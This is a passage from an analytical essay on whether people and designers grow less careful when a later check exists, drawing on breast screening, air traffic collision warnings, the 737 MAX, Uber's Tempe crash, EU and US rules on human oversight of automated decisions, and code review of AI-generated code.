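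*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on whether first readers decide differently when the second reader can see their decision. The data cover 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. First readers recalled 5.09% of the women in this group, compared with 5.35% when the second reader could see their decision.

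Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may recall more women when they expect a colleague to see their decision, that independent reading may train people to read differently, or that the centres differed. If the first explanation is right, the extra recalls did not find more cancers, since first readers detected cancer in 0.78% of women when their decisions were visible and 0.80% when they were hidden.

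Arbitration gives first readers another reason to recall doubtful cases, because someone else may overrule them. At centres where the second reader could see the first reader's decisions, first readers recalled 5.35% of women, but only 4.16% were recalled after arbitration. A first reader who recalls more doubtful cases for this reason would give the arbitration panel more work without missing more cancers. The English data can't show whether this happens, because every first reader had a second reader and every centre sent disagreements to arbitration.

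The second readers' behaviour is clearer. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader recalled her, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they couldn't. If the first reader had given the all-clear, second readers recalled about 2.3% of women either way. So seeing a colleague's all-clear did not seem to make them less likely to object, which would have been the most worrying sign that they were relaxing their checks.

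An earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues cite, is less reassuring. Screening found 83% of cancers when second readers could not see the first reader's decision and 76% when they could. The Dutch programme did not use arbitration, so the results may not apply to England, where the share of cancers found was about 82% under both arrangements.

Replacing one reader with AI would change what the remaining reader expects. If AI reads second, the first reader may relax more or less than before (upstream relaxation), depending on how good they think the AI is. If AI sorts the mammograms and sends the low-risk ones to a single reader, that reader has no colleague to rely on, but may look less closely because the software has already rated the image low-risk (automation bias). The total number of cancers found would reflect the software's accuracy as well as either effect. To isolate upstream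 relaxation, a screening programme could run the software on every mammogram but tell readers about it for only half of them, then compare the two halves using the decisions readers made before seeing its results.

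## Do controllers and pilots lean on collision warnings?

Some of the last checks in air traffic control are done by machines, whereas in hospitals the next check usually comes from another person. Machines don't get bored or learn to trust the people whose mistakes they catch. Those people could still become less careful, though, and it may make little difference to them whether the next check is a computer or a colleague, as long as they expect it to work.

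### The layers between two aircraft

Several layers of protection keep aircraft apart, and each should catch conflicts that earlier ones have let through.

| Layer | Who or what acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace design | Planners | Lays out routes so that aircraft following them stay apart |
| Separation | Controller | Keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart, often 1,000 feet vertically or five nautical miles horizontally |
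| Short-term conflict alert | Computer on the ground | Warns the controller on screen that two aircraft are getting too close |
| TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system | Computer in the cockpit | Tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be seconds away |
| See and avoid | Pilots | Look out of the window and steer clear |

TCAS is the most widely used type of airborne collision avoidance system, which international rules call ACAS. Its instruction to climb or descend is called a resolution advisory. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

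Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, describes such layers as a series of imperfect filters. He notes that most warnings stop an error from becoming an accident rather than prevent the error itself. They also depend on a person to respond. The conflict alert's real catch rate is the share of conflicts that the computer detects and the controller then resolves in time, which may be much lower than the share it detects.

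A conflict alert appears on the controller's own screen while there is still time to fix the problem, whereas the welfare office's caseworker gets no warning before the letter with a wrong decision goes out. If nobody else hears about the mistake, the controller faces few consequences, and workers have the most reason to relax when their errors are caught with few consequences for them.

### Rules against counting on the warning

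EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across much of Europe, classes the conflict alert as a safety net. The controller is supposed to keep aircraft apart without it, and the alert is a backup if that fails.

International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures require services to aircraft with TCAS to be "identical to those applicable to non-TCAS equipped aircraft", according to SKYbrary's *ACAS*, a guide for controllers. When controllers separate aircraft or suggest avoiding action, they must disregard anything an aircraft can do only because it has TCAS. For example, a controller may not let two aircraft pass closer together on the grounds that both crews would get a warning.

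The rule covers the service controllers provide, which others can observe, but it can't easily govern their attention. A controller could give every aircraft the same instructions and still scan the screen less often. Reporting may do more to discourage this. SKYbrary advises the pilot and the controller to file an incident report after a resolution advisory, so a controller whose mistake triggers an advisory can't count on the mistake going unnoticed.

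Other rules settle who is in charge once TCAS has issued an advisory. In a letter to its member states, ICAO cited guidance that pilots must avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, because this may bring the aircraft closer together. It also cited the rule that a controller must not try to change the flight path of an aircraft whose pilot has reported following an advisory.

A safety net also needs to be independent of the layer it backs up. A paper for an ICAO conference warned that if air traffic control began sharing components with ACAS, a single fault could disable both separation and collision avoidance. Sagan would have called this a common-mode error. Such a fault would be particularly dangerous if controllers had also relaxed, because they would lose the warning just when they needed it.

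### Should a safety net count towards the safety target?

Planners have to show that a new air traffic system will meet a target level of safety, the maximum acceptable accident rate. Eurocontrol's Safety Regulation Commission required them to meet the target without counting safety nets such as the conflict alert. Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets*, argued that this policy was irrational and would tend to hold back safety improvements. He wanted risk assessments to give safety nets full credit for the deaths they prevent.

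The table shows what each side could worry about. The figures are invented, and the target is one collision per 100 million flight hours.

| System | Collisions without the net | Share the net prevents | Collisions with the net | Meets the target if nets don't count? | Meets it if they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft closer together | 10.0 | 90% | 1.0 | No | Yes |
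| Better net, slightly worse separation | 1.2 | 95% | 0.06 | No | Yes |

The last row supports Brooker. The new system would have the fewest collisions of the three, but the Commission's policy would reject it.

The middle row shows what the policy guards against. If the net counts, planners can still meet the target after packing aircraft so closely that, without the net, collisions would be ten times as frequent as in today's system. This is Sagan's overcompensation, done openly and by calculation, and it can happen even if no controller becomes less careful. If the net then turns out to prevent 70% of collisions instead of 90%, there will be 3 per 100 million hours, three times as many as today's system would have with no net.

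Brooker's accounting is sound if planners know how well the safety net works, including how people behave around it. That seems hard to find out. In *Are There Good Air Traffic Management Safety Indicators For Very Safe Systems?*, Brooker (2007) observes that European air traffic management is so safe that it is very difficult to estimate the underlying rate of mid-air collisions or to detect changes in it. Planners who count the net must therefore rely largely on models. A reasonable compromise would be to count it but assume that it prevents far fewer collisions than the models predict.

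### When the backup becomes the primary means

Pilots have relied on a simpler warning, the altitude alerter. SKYbrary's *Altitude Alerter* (2023) explains that it warns the pilot when the aircraft is approaching a preset altitude or straying from it. Pilots are still supposed to watch the altimeter and use the alerter as a backup.

NASA (1978) analysed altitude-alerter incidents that pilots and others had reported to its confidential safety programme. Many people wrote that the alerter had made them less aware of their altitude, and this lack of awareness was a major factor in the incidents. Crews most often made altitude errors because they missed the signal or forgot to reset the device, usually because they were distracted. A pilot who waits for the signal instead of watching the altimeter is using the backup as the primary means and has no backup for the alerter.

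These reports are some of the most direct evidence from aviation of people relaxing because they expect a warning to catch their mistakes. But they come from people explaining what had already gone wrong, and NASA did not verify them. Pilots whose alerters had saved them from a mistake had less reason to write in, so the reports can't show whether alerters caused more altitude errors than they prevented. Finding that out would require comparing error rates on similar flights with and without alerters.

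A change in US rules around that time could have allowed a useful test of whether pilots relied on altitude alerts. It let airlines remove the sound that warned crews they were approaching their selected altitude and keep only a light, while the sound for straying from that altitude remained. NASA thought this might suit short flights. On long, uneventful flights, crews found the sound helpful, and NASA suggested that removing it would require more training in altitude awareness. If pilots had been relying on the sound, they should have made more errors just after losing it and fewer as they learned to watch the altimeter again.

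Pilots also have more reason to rely on the sound that comes before anything has gone wrong, because they can use it on every climb as a cue to level off. The other sound comes only after an error, so a pilot who waits for it will keep missing the assigned altitude. Such a warning is harder to build into a routine, but it also leaves less time to recover.

In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) left for future research the questions of when operators rely on warnings "as primary devices rather than as backup devices" and whether this is sound practice. They distinguished between automating control, where the pilot monitors the computer, and automating monitoring, where the computer monitors the pilot. They also quoted an airline training manager who found that good first officers became inactive or complacent after eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011 airliner.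 Those pilots had let a machine do the flying, so his observation is weak evidence of how pilots respond to a machine that checks them.

People may rely on a system more or less depending on how reliable it is. Wiener and Curry suspected that automatic equipment of intermediate reliability might be the most insidious, because it works often enough to seem highly reliable but fails often enough to catch the operator unprepared. The same could be true of warnings. When false alarms are frequent, people learn to ignore them. Crews are then unlikely to relax because of the warnings, but the warnings also help them catch fewer mistakes.

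Even a working alert may go unnoticed. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The cockpit voice recorder picked up an altitude alert during the descent, but the crew flew into the ground. A radar operator saw the descent on his screen but made only an ambiguous inquiry. Wiener and Curry treat this as a failure to monitor. The crew evidently trusted the autopilot, but there is no sign that they were counting on the alert.

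Warnings can still do far more good than harm. The ground proximity warning system, which alerts crews who are about to fly into terrain, became compulsory in the United States in 1974. Wiener and Curry report that such accidents then fell dramatically there and worldwide, even though pilots complained of frequent false alarms. Other improvements may have contributed, but any loss of attention to terrain clearly didn't cancel the gain.

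### No clean test of controllers

Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of a conflict alert or TCAS on how carefully controllers separate aircraft. Engineers test these systems in simulations, using conflicts modelled on European radar recordings and assumptions about how controllers and pilots respond to a warning. The simulations can show what happens after an alert, but not whether controllers would have allowed fewer conflicts without these systems.

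Counting collisions before and after an alert is installed would hardly show whether controllers lean on it, because collisions are so rare. Suppose a region averages one collision every ten years, and a new alert makes controllers so careless that the true rate doubles. The region would still have a 41% chance of seeing no more than one collision in the next ten years. If the rate had not changed, it would have a 26% chance of seeing two or more.

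Aircraft come closer than the minimum distance far more often than they collide, so researchers could count those cases instead. But a conflict alert may also record cases that nobody would have reported before, so the count could rise as soon as the alert is installed, even if controllers are just as careful. A fair comparison would run radar recordings from before and after installation through the same software and adjust for growing traffic.

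In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, Wiener and colleagues had crews fly simulated flights in two aircraft of the same family, the older DC-9-30 and the more automated MD-88. Two independent analyses found no statistically significant difference in the severity of the crews' errors, although Wiener and Curry had suspected that automation would lead to more serious ones. The aircraft differed in much more than their warnings, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to being checked.

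### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Zurich controller responsible for both aircraft was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and was busy with a third aircraft's delayed landing.

Technicians were working on the radar system that night, and the controller didn't know that the conflict alert no longer appeared on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own system and tried to telephone him, but the maintenance had also put the main phone line out of service.

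The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, they received a TCAS instruction to climb, while the cargo crew received one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The two safeguards had given opposite instructions, the kind of interaction that Perrow and Sagan warned about.

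The controller believed he had a better safety net than he did, which is the most dangerous situation in the earlier model of a caseworker's choice. His workload explains why he didn't watch his screen more closely just as well as reliance on an alert does, and he would have been just as busy if the alert had been working. To blame reliance, we would need some reason to think he would have looked sooner, or called his colleague back, if he had known the alert was missing. He may well have done so, which is reason enough to tell people whenever a check on their work is out of service.

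### Washington, 2025

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reports in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that all 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

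In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, failing to regularly review such routes and the available data, and not acting on earlier recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation" to keep traffic moving efficiently.

Under visual separation, a pilot tells the controller that the other aircraft is in sight and takes over responsibility for avoiding it. The controller can then let the two pass closer together than usual. This saves time, but the controller cannot be sure that the pilot has seen the right aircraft. KION, a Californian television station, reports that the NTSB found the helicopter crew were looking at a different aircraft when they thought they could see the jet. The controller was handling both helicopters and local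 traffic and described feeling "overwhelmed", although the NTSB considered the tower adequately staffed.

This is good evidence that the people who designed and ran the earlier layers relied too much on a human check at the end. It is weaker evidence of relaxation in the strict sense, in which controllers grow careless after a new check is added, because pilots were looking out for one another long before there were controllers. The efficient traffic flow that the NTSB mentions is closer to overcompensation, because the people running the system relied on pilots' eyesight to move more aircraft. To measure how much this reduced safety, investigators would need to know how the FAA would have run the route if pilots could not accept visual separation.

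Controllers are not allowed to count on TCAS, which warns pilots of possible collisions, but visual separation lets them count on the pilots, even at night over a bright city. The welfare office could make the same mistake if its written policy treats the supervisor as a backup but it sets caseworkers' quotas on the assumption that the supervisor will catch what they miss.

TCAS could not make up for the crews' failure to see each other, because it does not tell pilots to climb or descend so close to the ground. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* describes the NTSB's view that the crews would have had more time to react if the helicopter had been broadcasting its position through a working ADS-B system and the jet had carried a receiver. Crews with such equipment might look out of the window less. But looking had already failed at Washington, so the equipment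 would leave crews worse off only if they became much less watchful.

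## Do designers and regulators ask less of a system that a person will check?

Brooker wanted planners to count safety nets towards their safety targets, which Eurocontrol's commission did not allow. Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots routinely count one kind of safety net, a person who responds to an alarm. If they expect that person to prevent some accidents, they can meet their target with a less reliable automatic shutdown. These engineers are upstream workers, and they may choose the weaker shutdown after a careful calculation that the industry's standards allow.

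### How engineers give a person credit

Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes layer-of-protection analysis as a way of weighing a plant's dangers against its protections. Engineers estimate how often something will go wrong, multiply by the chance that each layer of protection fails, and compare the result with a target.

Suppose a fuel tank starts to overfill once in ten years, and the target is no more than one accident in 10,000 years. The protection may then fail in only one overfill out of 1,000. An automatic shut-off valve working alone would have to be that reliable. But if the engineers assume that an operator who hears an alarm will fail to stop the overfill only one time in ten, the valve may fail one time in 100:

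0.1 overfills a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

The table shows what happens if the operator is better or worse than the engineers assumed.

| How often the operator really fails | Average time between accidents with the cheaper valve | Average time between accidents with the better valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| 1 time in 10, as assumed | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
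| Half the time | 2,000 years | 20,000 years |
| Every time | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |

With the cheaper valve and an operator who fails half the time, accidents are five times as frequent as the target allows, and five times as frequent as they would be with the better valve and no operator.

Even if the operator performs exactly as assumed, this plant is no safer than it would be with the better valve and no operator. The offset is 100%, because the engineers used the whole benefit of the operator to justify a cheaper valve. Wilde's claim that drivers return to a fixed level of risk has little support, but these engineers do so on purpose. That can be sensible if the target is strict enough and the company spends the savings on reducing a more serious danger. However, if the operator is any less reliable than assumed, the plant is less safe than it would be with the better valve alone.

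The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, lets companies count an alarm and the operator's response to it as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10, under its guidance *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. A company that claims more must meet the stricter standard for automatic safety systems. Even a claim of 10 or less requires extra documentation, training and testing for the alarm. In the guidance, HSE doesn't specify how reliable companies should assume their operators are, and warns that methods for estimating this need expert use.

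Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, helped assess these analyses for British fuel depots after the 2005 explosion at Buncefield. He found that companies tended to be optimistic, especially about people. They seldom studied how operators did the job, and some used published error rates that didn't fit the situation. HSE refuses credit for an operator who relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, works a valve that another layer of protection also uses, or has other demands on their time. A welfare supervisor with a long queue of files might get no credit under that last condition.

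Chambers also asks how anyone can tell whether operators stay as reliable as first estimated. For a device with hidden faults, engineers multiply the failure rate by half the time between tests, so a valve that goes longer without a test counts as less reliable. For a person, they usually use a single probability of error that ignores the time since the last check. The estimate would therefore stay the same even if an operator gradually relaxed over several quiet years.

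Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* says that many analyses nevertheless count an operator as a layer of protection, and that safety teams often struggle to judge how much credit to give the operator. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* reports that some companies give people no credit, partly because human error is so hard to measure.

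### Proving that an aircraft is reliable

In aviation, backups help manufacturers prove that an aircraft is safe as well as make it safe. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that the FAA expects safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. No laboratory could run a part long enough to show this, but manufacturers can calculate how likely a part and its backup are to both fail. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million.

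The figure is accurate only if the failures are independent. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Indonesia, and the crew restarted them only after gliding out of the cloud. The industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Downer uses the case to argue that backups can make designers overconfident, so that they see less need for rigorous testing or extra strength. A single case can't show how common this is.

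Relying on a pilot can also reduce what a manufacturer has to prove about an aircraft's reliability. When a part fails, something has to detect the failure and switch to the backup. If a machine does this, the manufacturer must show that the machine is reliable too, and adding a backup for it raises the same problem again. If a pilot does it, the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the pilot is reliable, because the FAA assesses flight crews separately from aircraft. Downer says that this helps to prove the aircraft's reliability without necessarily making the aircraft safer. It may also protect the manufacturer, since courts and newspapers seldom blame manufacturers for a pilot's error.

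Downer adds that airliners are generally as safe as regulators predict. He credits this mostly to experience with earlier designs, which remains relevant because the FAA requires new designs to resemble old ones closely. That experience offers less protection when an existing aircraft gets a new kind of system.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a false reading from one sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

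When designing MCAS, Boeing had to rate how serious an unwanted activation would be. The ratings run from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic, and they determine how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing chose "major" for normal flight. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), this rating assumed that pilots would respond in time by recognising the movement, counteracting it with the controls, and following the procedure for switching off the motor if it continued. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

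The rating affected how closely Boeing examined the system. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that a major rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports that Boeing's engineers considered an activation lasting three seconds but not repeated activations.

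Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but under easier conditions than the crews later faced. The tests moved the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, without simulating the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor fault also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included MCAS moving the stabiliser as far as it could, but AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees of movement possible at low speed.

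Three crews are known to have faced the fault. Only one landed safely, flying the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, an off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the captain then switched off the stabiliser motor. After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude warnings, but not the stabiliser's movements or that he had switched off the motor. The crew's success therefore hid the most dangerous symptom from the people who repaired and flew the aircraft next, much as Rasmussen thought a working safeguard can hide a failure elsewhere.

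Three flights are enough to cast serious doubt on Boeing's assumption, but too few to estimate how often pilots would fail. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

Strong evidence indicates that counting on pilots contributed to the weaker design, because the requirements depended on the rating, and the rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. If Boeing had assumed that pilots might not recover, it would have had to treat an unwanted activation as a possible crash. Letting one faulty sensor trigger MCAS would then have been very hard to justify. A stronger design was possible, since Boeing's later version compares two sensors.

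This case differs from adding a supervisor to a welfare office, since the pilots would have been on board anyway. Boeing may also have wanted a lower rating for other reasons and used the pilots as a convenient justification. To find out, we would need to know what its engineers would have proposed if FAA guidance had not allowed them to assume that pilots would react quickly.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

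Uber's self-driving test cars relied on a person even more directly. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of them killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, which made her path harder to predict. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, then held back braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do.

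That delay was one of several choices that left more of the work to the operator.

| Before the crash | Uber's reason | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not brake for one second after detecting an emergency | A false alarm could cause an extreme and needless manoeuvre | Uber had removed the delay |
| The software did not brake hard if this would only soften a collision | Uber expected the operator to intervene | The software braked hard in these cases too |
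| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | Its radar could interfere with Uber's | Uber had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on |
| Each car had one operator instead of two | A tablet had simplified the second operator's job, and Uber could run more cars | Each car had two operators |

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to react. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

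Uber had reason to know that its operators were less reliable than its design required. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones, although it seldom reviewed its in-car camera recordings. Uber also weakened the human check by removing the second operator while its software still depended on that check.

Uber would have had the false alarms and the radar interference even without an operator in the car. But it could hardly have defended testing the car on public roads at 45 miles per hour without an operator when the software waited a second before braking. The operator's presence therefore seems to have been more an excuse for the weak braking than a cause of it, though it does seem to have been a cause of Uber's decision to test the car among pedestrians. That is close to what Sagan called overcompensation.

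The changes after the crash support this reading. Uber returned to public roads nine months later without the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But its cars were then driving at no more than 25 miles per hour, so this doesn't prove it could have safely removed the delay at 45.

Arizona also required less of companies that tested cars with an operator inside. Under an order the governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company testing empty cars had to state in writing that the cars met federal safety standards or had an exemption, and that they could reach a reasonably safe state if the software failed. Uber did not make this statement because it had an operator in each car. The lighter requirement may have made little practical difference, because the state had no process for checking whether the statements were true.

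### Laws that ask less when a person reviews the result

Some laws on automated decisions also set fewer requirements when a person is involved in each decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let people ask for human intervention and contest the result. If a human reviewer takes a real part in every decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, although the rest of the GDPR does.

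Adding a reviewer before each decision can remove the right under Article 22 to a human review afterwards. A hurried employee who approves hundreds of loan refusals a day may help an applicant much less than someone who will listen to a complaint. Other laws may still give the applicant a right to appeal.

European regulators' guidance says that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture isn't enough. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score, as the German agency SCHUFA does, can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Having a person at the end of the process may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article, but its draft still covers only decisions based solely on automated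 processing.

The EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses of software that it treats as high-risk, including public authorities' use of software to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, prepare material for a person's assessment, or look for unusual patterns in past decisions. A system that looks for such patterns must not be meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The provider must document why the exemption applies.

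The welfare office could not avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a supervisor. Its software drafts the decision, which is much more than preparing the file. It would probably also count as profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal circumstances, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that only sorted and indexed claimants' documents would have a better case for exemption. Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, does not apply to exempt systems. The law could then rely on a human assessment without requiring the provider to make it easier.

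Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, but it does not relax the requirements those systems must meet for accuracy, data and risk management. The extra checks therefore give the provider no legal ground to build a less accurate system, though it could still informally rely on them to do so if the requirements are loose enough to allow it.

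None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits and biometric identification, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

In the United States, human review can determine whether software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a device, and so doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't need to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, even if a doctor carefully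 reviews its results.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recognised that people may rely too much on software, particularly when they have little time. Software for urgent decisions would not qualify for exemption from the device rules, because a professional would be unlikely to have time to review its output independently. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption.

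This exemption depends on whether professionals can review the recommendation, not on whether they do. They could review far less often than they are able to. At the Sydney children's hospital that Westbrook's team observed, nurses made only 1% of the independent double checks that policy required. A company that explains its software's reasoning clearly may meet the legal test even if busy doctors hardly ever read the explanation.

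These laws give companies a reason to put a person in the process and some reason to spend less on the software, but they aren't evidence that companies do so. A company might test exempt software just as thoroughly because it fears lawsuits or wants to keep its customers.

### Does human oversight legitimise flawed algorithms?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green cites research suggesting that people are generally poor at the oversight these policies expect, because they defer to bad recommendations and often override good ones. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies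 and vendors shift responsibility onto the officials who use the algorithms.

A 2016 case in Wisconsin fits the second step. Eric Loomis objected that a judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether someone will reoffend, even though its maker kept the method secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores if they were not the deciding factor, and required written warnings about their limits. The judge's freedom to disagree with the score helped make a secret method acceptable in court. It is harder to know whether Wisconsin would otherwise have stopped using the program or demanded a better one.

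The first step in Green's argument is too strong if it means that human checks seldom work. In the randomised simulation by Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, which was separate from the study on the Sydney wards, an independent second check roughly halved the share of errors that experienced nurses missed. But Green needs only the weaker claim that lawmakers should not assume a check works without testing it. HSE allows limited credit for an operator and asks for evidence, whereas a decision can fall outside Article 22 because a person reviews it, even if no one has measured how many errors the reviewer catches.

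Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. For the welfare office, this could mean planting known errors in a trial set of files and counting how many the caseworker and supervisor find. This test would be slower and more expensive than requiring someone to sign each decision, but it would expose a weak check before claimants had to depend on it.

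One reply is that human reviewers have purposes besides catching errors. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns argues that justice can require someone to consider a case on its own merits rather than as an example of a pattern. For example, a claimant's income may look too high because an employer paid two months' wages at once. The software might apply its rule exactly as designed and still produce an absurd result, which a caseworker could discover by telephoning the employer. People who appeal also need someone with the power to change the decision, even if the system's average error rate is low.

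This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify holding the software to a lower standard. Someone who is good at hearing appeals may be no better than anyone else at spotting a wrong figure in the two-hundredth file of the day. Appeals also don't help claimants who don't realise a decision is wrong.

A regulator could require human judgement and still hold the software to the standard it would have to meet alone. At the fuel depot, this would mean buying the better valve and keeping the operator. The depot would meet its target even if the operator never responded to an alarm. This rule would cost more and give companies less reason to pay for human review. It would also rule out tools that are useful only because a person corrects them, such as software that produces a rough first draft. To allow those tools, a regulator would have to count some of the reviewer's corrections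 toward the standard, and would need good evidence of how many errors the reviewer catches in everyday work.

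## Do people who use AI at work leave the checking to others?

Programmers and lawyers often use AI to draft work that a colleague then reviews. They are supposed to check the draft themselves before passing it on. If they barely read it, they may be trusting the AI (automation bias) or expecting the reviewer to catch its mistakes (upstream relaxation). They may also be short of time, especially since AI lets each person produce more work for everyone to read.

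### Do programmers read AI's code before sending it on?

A colleague usually reviews a programmer's change to shared code before it takes effect. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Some interviewees complained that programmers no longer look at the code their AI tools produce. One said programmers send it out and expect "other people to be the checks and balances".

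These are reviewers' opinions about how careful other people are, and the survey results are more mixed. In the survey, reviewers compared how often they see various problems now with how often they saw them before AI-assisted coding.

| Problem | More often now | Less often now | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | Yes, more often |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% | Yes, more often |
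| The reviewer found problems the author should have caught | 35% | 28% | No |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% | No |
| The author's revisions did not address the reviewer's comments | 24% | 31% | Yes, less often |

Authors seem to understand less of what they submit, but the survey doesn't show a clear increase in the avoidable mistakes they leave. Reviewers who handle more changes may also see a problem more often even if the same share of changes has it. The interviewees may have had a worse experience than most, because Newman and colleagues mainly chose people with heavy review loads, and some worked on old code, where AI tools make more mistakes.

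When authors skip checking their AI-generated code, the reason is often unclear. One interviewee described asking authors about a choice in their code and hearing that "AI just did this and I left it like that". Those authors may have trusted the AI or relied on the reviewer to check it. Another interviewee mentioned having to complete three pull requests a week, which suggests time pressure.

AI may also have made being corrected less unpleasant. In the survey, 31% agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, and 12% disagreed. In the earlier model of a caseworker's choice, people take less care when a caught error has milder consequences for them.

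People's own accounts of their checking are more reassuring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use AI coding agents, which write code and run commands with some independence. About half (52%) said they carefully review most or all of the code, and 56% said they inspect the changed lines. Only 21% said they rely on another developer for review, and some of them presumably also check the code themselves. But people may overstate how carefully they check, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write.

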